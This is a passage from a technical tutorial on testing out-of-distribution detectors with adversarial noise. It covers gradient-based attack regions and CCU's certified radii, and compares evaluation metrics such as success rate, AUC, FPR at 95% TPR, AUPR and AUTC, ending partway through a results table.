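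The two published attacks also start from different noise. Hein and colleagues searched around smoothed noise, and Meinke and Hein searched around uniform noise.

### Searching for the highest score

Let $z$ be a noise image, $s$ the detector score and $A(z)$ the attack region around $z$. The ideal adversarial noise image is the valid image in that region with the highest score:

$$u^*(z) = \underset{u \,\in\, A(z)\,\cap\,[0,1]^d}{\arg\max}\; s(u),$$

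where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

When the score is plain confidence, it is already a maximum over the classes, so the tester doesn't have to choose a target class. The search raises the score of whichever class is currently highest. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), a study of attacks that start from OOD images, does choose a target class, because an unmodified OOD image has no correct label for an attack to move away from. The target is either a random class or the one with the lowest predicted probability.

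Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, because the score has many local peaks. PGD, the search that ACET runs during training, gives an approximate answer. It begins at some image $u_0$ in the region, often a random one. For a region that limits the change in each pixel, the gradient step and the projection back into the region fit in one line:

$$u_{t+1} = \Pi\big(u_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla s(u_t)\big),$$

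where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. Here the projection only has to clip each pixel separately. If a pixel of the noise image is 0.9 and the limit on the change is 0.3, the region would allow values from 0.6 to 1.2. But nothing above 1 is a valid pixel value, so the projection clips to the range from 0.6 to 1.0.

A single run may end on a low local peak, so the tester can restart from other random points and keep the highest-scoring image from all the runs. Restarts are especially useful when the score is a maximum over classes, because runs from different points may climb towards different classes.

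### Which gradient the attack follows

An attack on a classifier usually follows the gradient of the classification loss. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) stresses that an attack on a detector has to follow the gradient of the detector's score instead. For plain confidence, outlier exposure and ACET, that means differentiating the largest softmax probability or its logarithm, which any deep learning library does automatically. ODIN and Mahalanobis scoring need more care because both alter the image before scoring it.

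ODIN scores the shifted image $\tilde x$, and the direction in which each pixel shifts depends on the sign of a gradient. Differentiating through this step looks as if it needs second derivatives of the network. It doesn't, because the sign function is flat everywhere except where it jumps. A tiny change in $x$ normally leaves all the signs alone and moves $\tilde x$ by exactly the same amount as $x$. So, for almost every $x$,

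$$\nabla s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \nabla_{\tilde x}\,\max_k p_k(\tilde x;T).$$

The attacker computes one gradient to find $\tilde x$, then computes the gradient of the temperature-scaled confidence at $\tilde x$ and uses it to update $x$. Each step therefore takes twice as much computation.

For single-layer Mahalanobis scoring, let $k$ be the class with the nearest average and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Without the input step, the gradient is

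$$\nabla s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = 2\,J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_k - \phi(x)\big).$$

Following it pulls the features towards that class's average. With the input step included, the attacker evaluates the same expression at the shifted image.

An attacker can also leave the input step out of the search, as *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) does for Mahalanobis scoring. The gradient is then slightly wrong for the full detector, but the step is small, so the two gradients may be close. *ATOM* (2020), which introduces a training method based on hard outliers, uses the same attack objective for plain confidence, ODIN, outlier exposure, ACET and CCU. For Mahalanobis scoring, it uses another objective built from the scores of several layers and the weights of the logistic regression that combines them, so gradient attacks on the multi-layer version are possible.

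Meinke and Hein write that they maximised the confidence or minimised the score of each method, but they do not explain how they treated the input step. This omission hardly matters for their verdict on ODIN and Mahalanobis scoring, because their search succeeded on every noise image against both methods on all five datasets. It would matter if either detector had appeared to withstand the attack, because a poor gradient makes a search less effective.

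### A box and an ellipsoid

Hein and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by at most 0.3, which makes the region a box, or more exactly a cube with one dimension for every pixel value:

$$A(z) = \{u : \lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3\}.$$

At test time they took 200 steps of 0.0075. These add up to 1.5 per pixel, five times the distance from the centre of the box to its edge, so the search has room to change direction.

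A limit of 0.3 is generous for noise, since it lets a mid-grey pixel take any value from 0.2 to 0.8. In a CIFAR-sized image, a corner of the box is 16.6 from the centre in Euclidean distance, while two independent uniform noise images are typically 22.6 apart. Even so, Hein and colleagues looked at adversarial images made from their MNIST and CIFAR-10 noise and saw nothing resembling digits or photographs.

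Meinke and Hein measured distance differently, because equal Euclidean distances between images can correspond to very different visual changes. They computed the covariance matrix of the training images, including randomly cropped and flipped versions. In some directions the training images barely vary (pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, for instance, are nearly always black), which would make the matrix impossible to invert reliably. So they raised every eigenvalue below a millionth of the largest one to that level. With $C$ for the corrected matrix, the distance and the region are

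$$d(x,y) = \big\lVert C^{-1/2}(x-y)\big\rVert_2, \qquad A(z) = \{u : d(u,z) \le R\}.$$

This region is an ellipsoid. It extends $R\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ from the centre along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, so it is long in directions where the training images vary a lot and short where they vary little. Because of the floor on the eigenvalues, the longest axis can be at most a thousand times the shortest. Photographs vary mostly in overall brightness and broad patches of light and dark, and very little in fine checkerboard patterns. The attack can therefore change the large-scale appearance of the noise a lot but its finest detail very little.

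To search the ellipsoid, Meinke and Hein transformed the images by $C^{-1/2}$, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $R$. If a step ended outside the ball, the projection shortened the new point's displacement from the centre to length $R$. The step size started at 3 and grew by a factor of 1.1 after every successful step. After every unsuccessful step, the attack undid the step and halved the step size.

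The valid pixel range complicates this because it is a simple box in the original coordinates but a tilted one in the transformed coordinates. After each step, Meinke and Hein therefore returned to the original coordinates and clipped the pixels to between 0 and 1. Clipping can push the image out of the ellipsoid again, so at the end of each run they alternated ten times between projecting onto the ellipsoid and clipping. This procedure converges to a point in both sets because both are convex, but after ten rounds an image could still be very slightly outside one of them.

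| | Hein and colleagues | Meinke and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Starting images | Smoothed noise | Uniform noise |
| Attack region | Box, 0.3 per pixel | Ellipsoid, with a separate radius for each image |
| Steps per run | 200 | 500 |
| Step size | 0.0075, fixed | 3 at first, then adaptive |
| Runs per image | Restarts not specified | 50 |

With 200 noise images, 50 runs per image and 500 steps per run, Meinke and Hein's attack takes 5 million gradient steps for each method on each dataset, or 250 million for ten methods on five datasets. The deep ensemble needs gradients from five networks at every step. Using 500 steps per run seems ample, since *Better the Devil you Know* reports that attacks starting from OOD images usually converge within 100 iterations. However, those attacks were on other detectors and searched other regions, and an ellipsoid with such unequal axes may take longer to search.

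Researchers have since used the gradient search mostly on photographs, where the allowed changes have to be much smaller. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) limits the change per pixel to 8/255, or about 0.03, in an attack on CIFAR-10 detectors, so that the altered image keeps its meaning. A change of 0.3 per pixel could turn a photograph of a wolf into something a person might take for a dog, and a detector trained on dogs would then be right to accept it. Static has no meaning to preserve, so the tester can allow larger changes as long as they don't create a recognisable object.

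*RODEO* (2025) is a method that trains detectors on generated outliers. Its evaluation includes PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, along with two stronger automated attacks. The PGD attack takes 10,000 gradient steps per image, fewer than Meinke and Hein's 25,000. But the attacks in *RODEO* make in-distribution images look like outliers as well as making outliers look in-distribution. The two noise attacks, by contrast, alter only the noise, which is then compared with untouched test images.

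### How large the ellipsoid is

Meinke and Hein used CCU to set the radius $R$. For each noise image, they chose the largest ellipsoid on which they could prove that CCU's confidence stays below 1.1 times the minimum possible. This bound is 11% with ten classes and 1.1% with a hundred.

The proof starts from CCU's formula, a weighted average of the classifier's probability for a class and the uniform probability $1/M$. The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so replacing it with 1 gives an upper bound that depends only on the ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density. This bound rises with the ratio, so the task is to find how large the ratio can become within distance $R$ of the noise image $z$.

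Both densities are sums of Gaussian bumps. By the triangle inequality, moving a distance $R$ can bring the image at most $R$ closer to the centre of any in-distribution bump, and can take it at most $R$ further from the centre of any OOD bump. Assuming that all of this happens at once gives

$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\max\{d(z,\mu_k)-R,\,0\}^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\big(d(z,\nu_l)+R\big)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\right)},$$

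where $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ are the centres, widths and heights of the in-distribution bumps, and $\nu_l$, $\theta_l$ and $\beta_l$ are those of the OOD bumps. The maximum with zero covers the case in which the region reaches a bump's centre, where the bump can't get any higher. The bound on the confidence is then

$$\max_{d(x,z)\le R}\hat p_k(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1 + M\,b(R)/\lambda}{1 + b(R)/\lambda},$$

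with $\lambda$ again the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs. The bound is cautious, because a real image normally can't approach every in-distribution centre and retreat from every OOD centre at the same time.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $1.1/M$ and solving for $b$ gives

$$b(R) = \frac{0.1\,\lambda}{M - 1.1}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the bound on the density ratio must be at most 1/89 for ten classes and at most 1/989 for a hundred.

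There is no formula for the $R$ that satisfies this equation, but $b(R)$ increases with $R$, so bisection finds it. Suppose there is one bump of each kind, both of the same height and centred 30 units from the noise image, with a width of 1 for the in-distribution bump and 2 for the OOD bump. A radius of 0 satisfies the limit of 1/89 and a radius of 30 does not. The midpoint, 15, is too large, so the answer lies between 0 and 15. The next midpoint, 7.5, is small enough, which leaves the interval from 7.5 to 15. Continuing in this way leads to a radius of about 9.85, and twenty halvings determine it to within 0.00003.

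The method requires the confidence bound to be low enough at the noise image itself, because otherwise no radius exists. Meinke and Hein encountered no uniform noise image that failed this requirement.

In the example, the radius is just under a third of the distance to the centres, a ratio largely explained by the bumps' widths. When the noise is far away and the bumps' heights matter little, the limit on the radius $R$ approximately satisfies $(D-R)/\sigma = (D+R)/\theta$, where $D$ is the distance to both centres. This gives $R = D(\theta-\sigma)/(\theta+\sigma)$, which is $D/3$ when the OOD bump is twice as wide and $D/2$ when it is three times as wide. In this simplified picture, a CCU model with wider OOD bumps certifies larger regions, so every rival detector faces a harder attack.

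### Whether the region is fair

An obvious objection is that Meinke and Hein tested all ten methods in a region where their own method, CCU, could not do worse than the others. The region is an ellipsoid whose radius comes from CCU and whose shape comes from the covariance metric in CCU's density models.

The objection is correct about CCU's own result. On every dataset, CCU gives at least 94% of the test images a confidence above $1.1/M$, so the median confidence that an attack has to beat is also above that level, and no image in the certified region can reach that median. The attack's success rate of zero against CCU therefore follows from the proof. Meinke and Hein acknowledge that their method passes "by construction", but they still ran the attack on it.

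A region that suits CCU isn't necessarily a bad one for other methods. ACET withstood the attack on nearly every noise image, even though the region wasn't chosen using ACET. Ordinary networks also failed in an earlier attack that used a box instead of the ellipsoid and had nothing to do with CCU. In that attack, Hein and colleagues raised the average confidence of ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to 100.0%. The choice of region therefore can't be the whole reason that plain confidence fails. For several other methods, including the deep ensemble and Mahalanobis scoring, neither study ran a box attack.

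The objection matters most for the ranking of CCU above ACET. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, write that CCU's technique gives only weak guarantees against attacks within a box, and no meaningful ones around images that resemble the training data. Their example is a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100, which a CIFAR-10 detector should reject. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 made a network trained with outlier exposure overconfident on the photograph. The same altered photograph also made CCU overconfident, although the attack had not targeted CCU, while ACET's confidence stayed low.

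A single photograph can only illustrate the weakness against boxes, and this one changes the starting image as well as the region. But the weakness makes sense geometrically. The ellipsoid is very thin in the directions of fine grain, so even a small box around the same image has corners outside it, which CCU's proof doesn't cover. A fairer comparison of CCU and ACET would include a region that neither method had supplied, such as the 0.3 box around uniform noise.

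### What the regions contain

A large region could also contain a legible digit. A detector would be right to accept that digit, but the test would count this as a failure. Because their attack sometimes found images quite far from the original noise, Meinke and Hein checked whether any certified region contained a training or test image. They examined the regions around all 200 noise images for each dataset and found none. They consider this a justification for their choice of region.

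The check is weaker than it sounds, because CCU's proof already rules out most of the possible failures. CCU gives every image in a certified region a confidence of at most $1.1/M$, so an image with a higher confidence can't be in one. The lowest confidence CCU gives any test image is 33% on MNIST and 29% on FashionMNIST, so no test image from either dataset could have been in a certified region. On CIFAR-10, only the 529 of 10,000 test images with a confidence below 11% could have been in one. The corresponding numbers are 130 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for SVHN.

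The check also doesn't cover images outside the two datasets. A new handwritten digit, or an MNIST digit with some static added, is as legible as one in MNIST but would not be counted. CCU's low confidence doesn't rule out such images either, since CCU also gives low confidence to 5.3% of the real CIFAR-10 test set. Meinke and Hein report only that no region contained a dataset image, not the distance to the nearest one, so it is hard to tell how close any region came to containing one.

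ACET's results provide some better evidence. On MNIST, the ACET network misclassifies only 0.6% of test digits and is usually confident about them. If a certified region had contained a clear, easy-to-reach digit, an attack that maximises this network's confidence would probably have found it. Yet in 200 regions, the attack never raised the network's confidence above that of the median test digit. This argument assumes that the attack worked against ACET. Looking at the adversarial images is still the most direct check, and a tester can inspect all 200.

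If the region is too large, even a perfect detector fails. In the extreme case, the region is the whole set of valid images, including every photograph of a cat, so the attack has a success rate of 100% against any detector that accepts cats. If the region is too small, the attack can't move far from plain noise, and nearly every detector passes, just as it would without a search. The useful sizes lie in between, but there is no exact rule for choosing one.

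Meinke and Hein's radii also vary with the dataset and the trained CCU model. This limits comparisons across datasets, since a method's success rate may be higher on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN because the detector is weaker or only because the region is larger. Anyone who repeats the test with a retrained CCU model will also get somewhat different regions. A tester can avoid both problems by fixing the region independently of the detectors and repeating the attack at several sizes. The results would show the size at which each detector begins to fail, and readers could look at the images found there and judge whether they are still noise.

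## Computing success rate and AUC

After the attack, the tester has two lists of scores for each detector. One contains the scores of the unaltered in-distribution test images, and the other contains the highest score the search found around each noise image. Meinke and Hein summarise the two lists as a success rate and an AUC. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they work equally well for a confidence, a negative distance or any other detector score.

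### Two definitions and a small example

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test images and $u_1, \dots, u_m$ the adversarial noise images. The success rate (SR) is the share of adversarial noise images that score above the median test image:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : s(u_j) > \operatorname{median}_i\, s(x_i)\,\}.$$

It counts the attack's successes, so lower is better for the detector. The AUC compares every test image with every adversarial noise image. It is the share of these pairs in which the test image scores higher, with ties counting one half:

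$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\Big(\#\{(i,j) : s(x_i) > s(u_j)\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{(i,j) : s(x_i) = s(u_j)\}\Big).$$

Suppose five real images score 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and four adversarial noise images score 0.10, 0.70, 0.96 and 1.00. The median real score is 0.95. Two of the four noise images exceed it, so the success rate is 50%. The AUC is the share of the 20 pairs of one real and one noise image in which the noise image scores lower. The noise image at 0.10 scores below all five real images, the one at 0.70 below four, the one at 0.96 below two, and the one at 1.00 below none. That makes 11 pairs, so the AUC is 55%.

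The same numbers can be arranged by real image:

| Score of the real image | Noise images scoring higher | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The middle row gives the success rate. The average of the last column is 45%, which is 100% minus the AUC.

Each row also corresponds to a possible threshold. If the operator sets the threshold at a real image's score, the last column is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of noise the detector wrongly accepts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real images it accepts. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the area under it. If $F(\tau)$ is the FPR at the threshold that accepts a share $\tau$ of the real images,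 then

$$\text{SR} = F\!\left(\tfrac12\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \int_0^1 F(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The success rate is therefore the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that accepts half of the real images. The AUC averages over all thresholds. (Five images can't be split exactly in half, but the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 can.)

Both measures have a chance level of 50%. A tester can check this by replacing the noise with a second set of real images, which should give a success rate and an AUC of about 50%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor reinforcement learning agents, shows why this check is useful. It includes runs of a simulated lunar lander in which nothing goes wrong but the later part of each run is labelled as anomalous. One detector had an AUC of 0.812 on these runs (95% confidence interval 0.761 to 0.865), presumably because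 its scores drift during a normal run. An AUC of 0.8 for that detector would therefore not be evidence that it had found an anomaly.

### How far one measure determines the other

The success rate limits the values the AUC can take. This limit follows from the definitions by simple arithmetic, though Meinke and Hein don't state it.

Let the success rate be $s$ and assume there are no ties. A successful noise image scores above the median, so between none and half of the real images score higher than it does. An unsuccessful one scores below the median, so between half and all of the real images score higher. Averaging over the noise images gives

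$$\frac{1-s}{2} \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

For the small example, with $s = 50\%$, the range is from 25% to 75%, and the AUC of 55% lies inside it.

All 55 pairs of values that Meinke and Hein publish, including those for ACET2, also satisfy the bound. On MNIST, the GAN-based method has a success rate of 43.5%, which allows an AUC between 28.3% and 78.3%, and they report 54.4%. A success rate of 100% allows an AUC between 0% and 50%. Outlier exposure has this success rate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with reported AUCs of 35.2% and 0.0%. Anyone repeating the test can use the bound to catch mistakes. For instance, a success rate of 0% with an AUC of 5% suggests that the tester reversed the score in one calculation but not in the other.

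The range is always 50 points wide, so the AUC adds a lot of information. If each attack ended either above every real image or below every real image, the AUC would be exactly $1-s$. ACET2 on CIFAR-10 comes close to this, with a success rate of 64.5% and an AUC of 35.9%. For Monte Carlo dropout on FashionMNIST, the success rate of 72.5% would give an AUC of 27.5%, but the reported AUC is 47.1%. So on average, at least 27% of the real images still scored above a noise image that successfully attacked dropout.

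The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On MNIST, the success rate is 99.0% for dropout and 100% for outlier exposure, which slightly favors dropout. But the AUC is 8.6% for dropout and 35.2% for outlier exposure, which favors outlier exposure. The difference in AUC has little practical value, since both detectors rank attacked noise above the typical digit. To reject that noise, an operator would also have to reject more than half of the real digits.

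### What a success rate of zero can hide

Setting the threshold at the median makes success hard for the attacker, because a noise image must score higher than half of the real images. Each success is a clear failure of the detector, so a high success rate is strong evidence against it. A low success rate is weaker evidence in its favour, because a detector in practical use would need a lower threshold to avoid rejecting half of all legitimate inputs, and more noise images could pass that threshold.

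Suppose every adversarial noise image scores just below the median. The success rate is then 0%, the best possible value, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the real images would also accept all of the noise. The AUC would reveal this problem because it would be about 50%.

A detector's success rate and AUC can both look excellent even when it accepts every adversarial noise image. Suppose every noise image scores just above the lowest 5% of real images. The success rate is 0%, and the AUC is 95% because 95% of the real images score above each noise image. But the threshold that accepts 95% of the real images also accepts all the noise images.

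The FPR at 95% TPR measures this directly. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lowering the threshold can only let more noise through, so this rate is never below the success rate. Hein and colleagues report it next to the AUC. A detector with a high AUC can still accept much of the noise. For an ordinary network trained on SVHN, a house number scored above smoothed noise 94.3% of the time, but the 95% threshold accepted 32.5% of the noise.

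Meinke and Hein don't report this rate for their attack, though it would have been informative about ACET. On SVHN, ACET has a success rate of 3.0% and an AUC of 96.5%. By the same kind of arithmetic as before, these two values are consistent with an FPR at 95% TPR from 3% to about 43%. A rate near 3% would mean that a few attacks succeeded completely and the rest failed, while one near 43% would mean that many attacked images got past the threshold operators actually use.

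The same gap affects CCU's proof on CIFAR-10, which limits the confidence in the attack region to 11%. Slightly more than 5% of the real test images also have confidence below 11%, so the threshold that accepts 95% of them is slightly below 11%. The proof alone therefore doesn't rule out that some noise images pass this threshold. However, the highest confidence the attack reached was below that of every test image, so none of the noise images it found passed.

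Papers disagree about which class counts as positive, which changes what the FPR means. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some papers treat in-distribution images as positive, some treat OOD images as positive, and some don't specify. Definitions still vary in later papers. *What Information Matters?* (2026), which covers detection on graphs, describes the FPR at 95% TPR as the share of in-distribution samples the detector wrongly flags. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD samples as positive for the AUC but sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of the in-distribution data correctly.

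In the small example, accepting at least 95% of the real images means accepting all five, which also accepts three of the four noise images, or 75%. Flagging at least 95% of the noise images means flagging all four, which also flags all five real images, or 100%. Either number could appear in a table under the same heading. The AUC avoids this ambiguity because reversing the scores and swapping the classes together leaves it unchanged.

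### Ranking and absolute confidence

The success rate, the AUC and the FPR at 95% TPR all ignore the size of the scores. The mean maximal confidence (MMC) does the opposite. It averages the confidence over a set of images,

$$\text{MMC} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \max_k p_k(u_j),$$

without comparing them with real images.

Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network was overconfident on smoothed noise, with an MMC of 46.3%. But its MMC on real digits was 99.1%, and it separated digits from noise almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.8% and an FPR of 0.0% at 95% TPR.

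ODIN at a high temperature shows the reverse. With ten classes and a temperature of 1,000, ODIN gives a score of about 10.15% to a real image whose top logit is 15 above its average logit, and about 10.4% to an adversarial noise image whose top logit is 40 above its average. The MMC is close to the ideal 10% for both, but the noise scores higher. In Meinke and Hein's test, ODIN's AUC was 0.0% on all five datasets.

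If the operator only applies a threshold to the confidence, it is enough for the images to be ranked correctly. If another program reads the confidence as a probability, the value itself also has to be reasonable. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested digit classifiers on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters. Outlier exposure had an AUC of 92.7% but an average confidence of 87.9% on the letters, and ACET had an AUC of 95.9% and an average confidence of 75.0%. Their own method, GOOD, trains on a proved upper bound on the confidence around OOD images. Its strictest version had an AUC of 99.0% and an average confidence of 27.1%. A program that multiplied the probability of a misread digit by the harm it would cause would do badly with the first two networks, despite their high AUCs.

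Averages can also hide a few bad cases. Hein and colleagues' ACET network for MNIST had an MMC of 16.2% on adversarial noise, which seems safely low, but 4.2% of those images passed the 95% threshold.

### Precision and recall

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If real images are the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are real, and recall is the share of real images that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the AUC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, and that the AUPR takes the class proportions into account.

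This also makes the AUPR hard to interpret when the test setup determines the proportions of positives and negatives. Plain confidence on CIFAR-100 has an AUC of 81.0% against the classroom photographs from LSUN, but Meinke and Hein report an AUPR of 99.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues count only 300 images in that LSUN set. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images as positives, a random ranking would have an AUPR of about 97%.

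For adversarial noise the effect is even more misleading. If all 200 noise images score above all 10,000 real ones, the success rate is 100% and the AUC is 0%. With real images as positives, the precision starts near zero but soon rises because there are only 200 noise images. The AUPR is therefore about 92%, compared with about 1% when noise is the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions for this reason, and *OpenMIBOOD* combines them in a harmonic mean, which would be about 2% here.

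*What Information Matters?* recommends the AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, since the AUC can then look too optimistic. This is good advice if the test set has the same proportion of OOD inputs as real use. In a noise test, though, the number of noise images mostly depends on the computing time available, so the AUPR partly depends on it too.

An operator who knows how common OOD inputs are can instead calculate the precision at the chosen threshold, which is the fraction of flagged inputs that are OOD. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 80% of the OOD inputs and 5% of the real ones. It then flags 80 OOD inputs and 495 real ones, so its precision is only 14%. If half of the inputs were OOD, the precision would be 94%, but the AUC would be the same.

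### Measuring the distance between the scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that the usual metrics capture how much the two sets of scores overlap but not how far apart they are. Two detectors can both have an AUC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the scores of real and OOD images and the other leaves almost none. With the narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold would let through many OOD inputs or reject many real ones.

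Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires an OOD score between 0 and 1, where higher means more out-of-distribution. They plot two error rates against the threshold, the share of real images the detector flags and the share of OOD images it misses, and average the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}.$$

OOD images count as positives, so AUFPR is the area for flagged real images and AUFNR is the area for missed OOD images. The best value is 0, the worst is 1, and an uninformative detector gets 0.5.

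These areas turn out to be simple averages. A real image with a score of 0.3 is above every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to its curve's area. An OOD image with a score of 0.8 is below every threshold from 0.8 to 1, so it contributes 0.2. If the OOD score is 1 minus the confidence, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac12\big(1 - (\text{MMC}_{\text{in}} - \text{MMC}_{\text{out}})\big).$$

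For a confidence detector, the AUTC therefore contains the same information as the difference between two MMCs and has the same weakness. Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had an MMC of 99.1% on real digits and 100.0% on adversarial noise. That gives an AUTC of 0.50, the value for a detector with no information. The AUC is 3.1%, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. The AUTC does not reflect this because all the scores are close to 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes their measure, and they recommend reporting it with error rates at a fixed threshold.

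Their comparison of two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP, shows why the fixed threshold is needed. SNGP combines a distance-preserving network with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. The table gives the results in per cent, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD images | Detector | AUC | AUTC | OOD images missed |
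|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses more than three times as many images at this threshold. A detector with better average separation can still make more errors at the threshold the operator has chosen.

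Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that many evaluations in effect give each OOD dataset its own threshold, which is as unrealistic as tuning ODIN separately for each one. When they set ODIN's threshold for each dataset to balance the two kinds of error, it missed 18.5% of the SVHN images, compared with 50.9% at the fixed threshold. The success rate and the FPR at 95% TPR avoid this problem because their thresholds depend only on the real images.

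The AUTC has not replaced the older measures in the later work discussed here. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (Hahn, Voets and colleagues, 2025) describes the AUTC but defines its own score, which compares a weld-quality model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar types of weld. That score can't be used for noise, which has no correct label. *OpenMIBOOD* and *What Information Matters?* rely on the AUC, the AUPR and the FPR at 95% TPR.

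*Bounded AUKS* (2026), a proposal from the related field of anomaly detection, still raises the problem that an AUC of 1.0 can occur whether the margin between the two score distributions is wide or negligible. It measures their separation only within a limited range of thresholds. The lower end of that range is the median plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme scores hardly affect. This excludes low thresholds that would flag a large share of normal samples.

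### Ties and saturated scores

Rounding makes ties more common than they would be in exact arithmetic, where they are rare. In the common 32-bit format, a ten-class softmax returns exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds all the others by about 19. Two images whose top logits lead by 20 and 40 therefore have the same confidence, even though their logits are clearly different.

Suppose 60% of the real images and all of the adversarial noise images have a confidence of exactly 1. The median real score is 1 and no noise image can exceed it, so the success rate is 0%. The detector appears to have withstood every attack, although every attack reached the maximum confidence. The AUC is 30%, because each noise image ties with 60% of the real images, a tie counts as half, and no real image scores higher. Without ties, a success rate of 0% would imply an AUC of at least 50%, so the lower AUC shows that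 there are ties.

The AUC's half-credit for ties can also be too generous. A detector that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 50% but can't separate any pair of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a conservative AUC, which leaves out the ties:

$$\text{cAUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\,\#\{(i,j) : s(x_i) > s(u_j)\}.$$

It is 0% for both the constant detector and the saturated one. Some trained models had confidences that were indistinguishable because of limited numerical precision, but the two versions of the AUC agreed for all published results.

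A tester can also prevent the problem. Counting a noise image that equals the median as a success would change the success rate in the saturated example from 0% to 100%. It is better still to replace the confidence by

$$-\log \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{f_l(x) - f_{k^*}(x)},$$

where $k^*$ is the class with the largest logit. This quantity orders images exactly as the confidence does but keeps growing after the confidence has rounded to 1.

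### Sampling error

With 200 noise images per dataset, one image changes the success rate by half a percentage point. Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate for such images could be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no successes in 200 independent trials is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 1.5\%$, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 noise images.

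ACET's success rate of 0.0% on MNIST is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. CCU's zero, by contrast, follows from the proof. On SVHN, ACET's 3.0% corresponds to six successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. Its 3.5% on CIFAR-100 corresponds to seven successes, one image more than on SVHN.

The AUC has a sampling error too. It averages, over the noise images, the share of real images that score higher. This share lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error due to the 200 noise images is at most

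$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{AUC}\,(1-\text{AUC})}{200}},$$

or 3.5 percentage points when the AUC is 50%. The error due to the real images is much smaller, because there are at least 10,000 of them. On CIFAR-10, dropout has an AUC of 23.9% and the GAN-based method 25.3%. Each value could have a standard error of about 3 points, so this comparison does not establish which of the two is better.

Hendrycks and Gimpel checked their AUCs with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, whose statistic is a rescaled AUC. The test shows only whether an AUC differs from the chance level of 50%, which is rarely in doubt after a successful attack. To compare two detectors, a tester can attack both starting from the same noise images, then resample those images many times and compute the difference in AUC each time. The spread of the differences indicates how much of the gap could be due to the choice of noise. The spread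 doesn't include variation from retraining the networks, which could be larger, or error from attacks that didn't reach the highest score in the region.

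## Reading the published comparison

Meinke and Hein attacked 200 uniform noise images for each of ten detectors on each of five datasets. The table covers six of the detectors. Each cell gives three percentages: the AUC on plain uniform noise, the attack's success rate, and the AUC on adversarial noise. A perfect detector would have 100 / 0 / 100.

| Detector | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
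|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 95.2 / 100.0 / 1.4 | 96.9 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 / 0.1 |
| ODIN | 98.2 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 97.9 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
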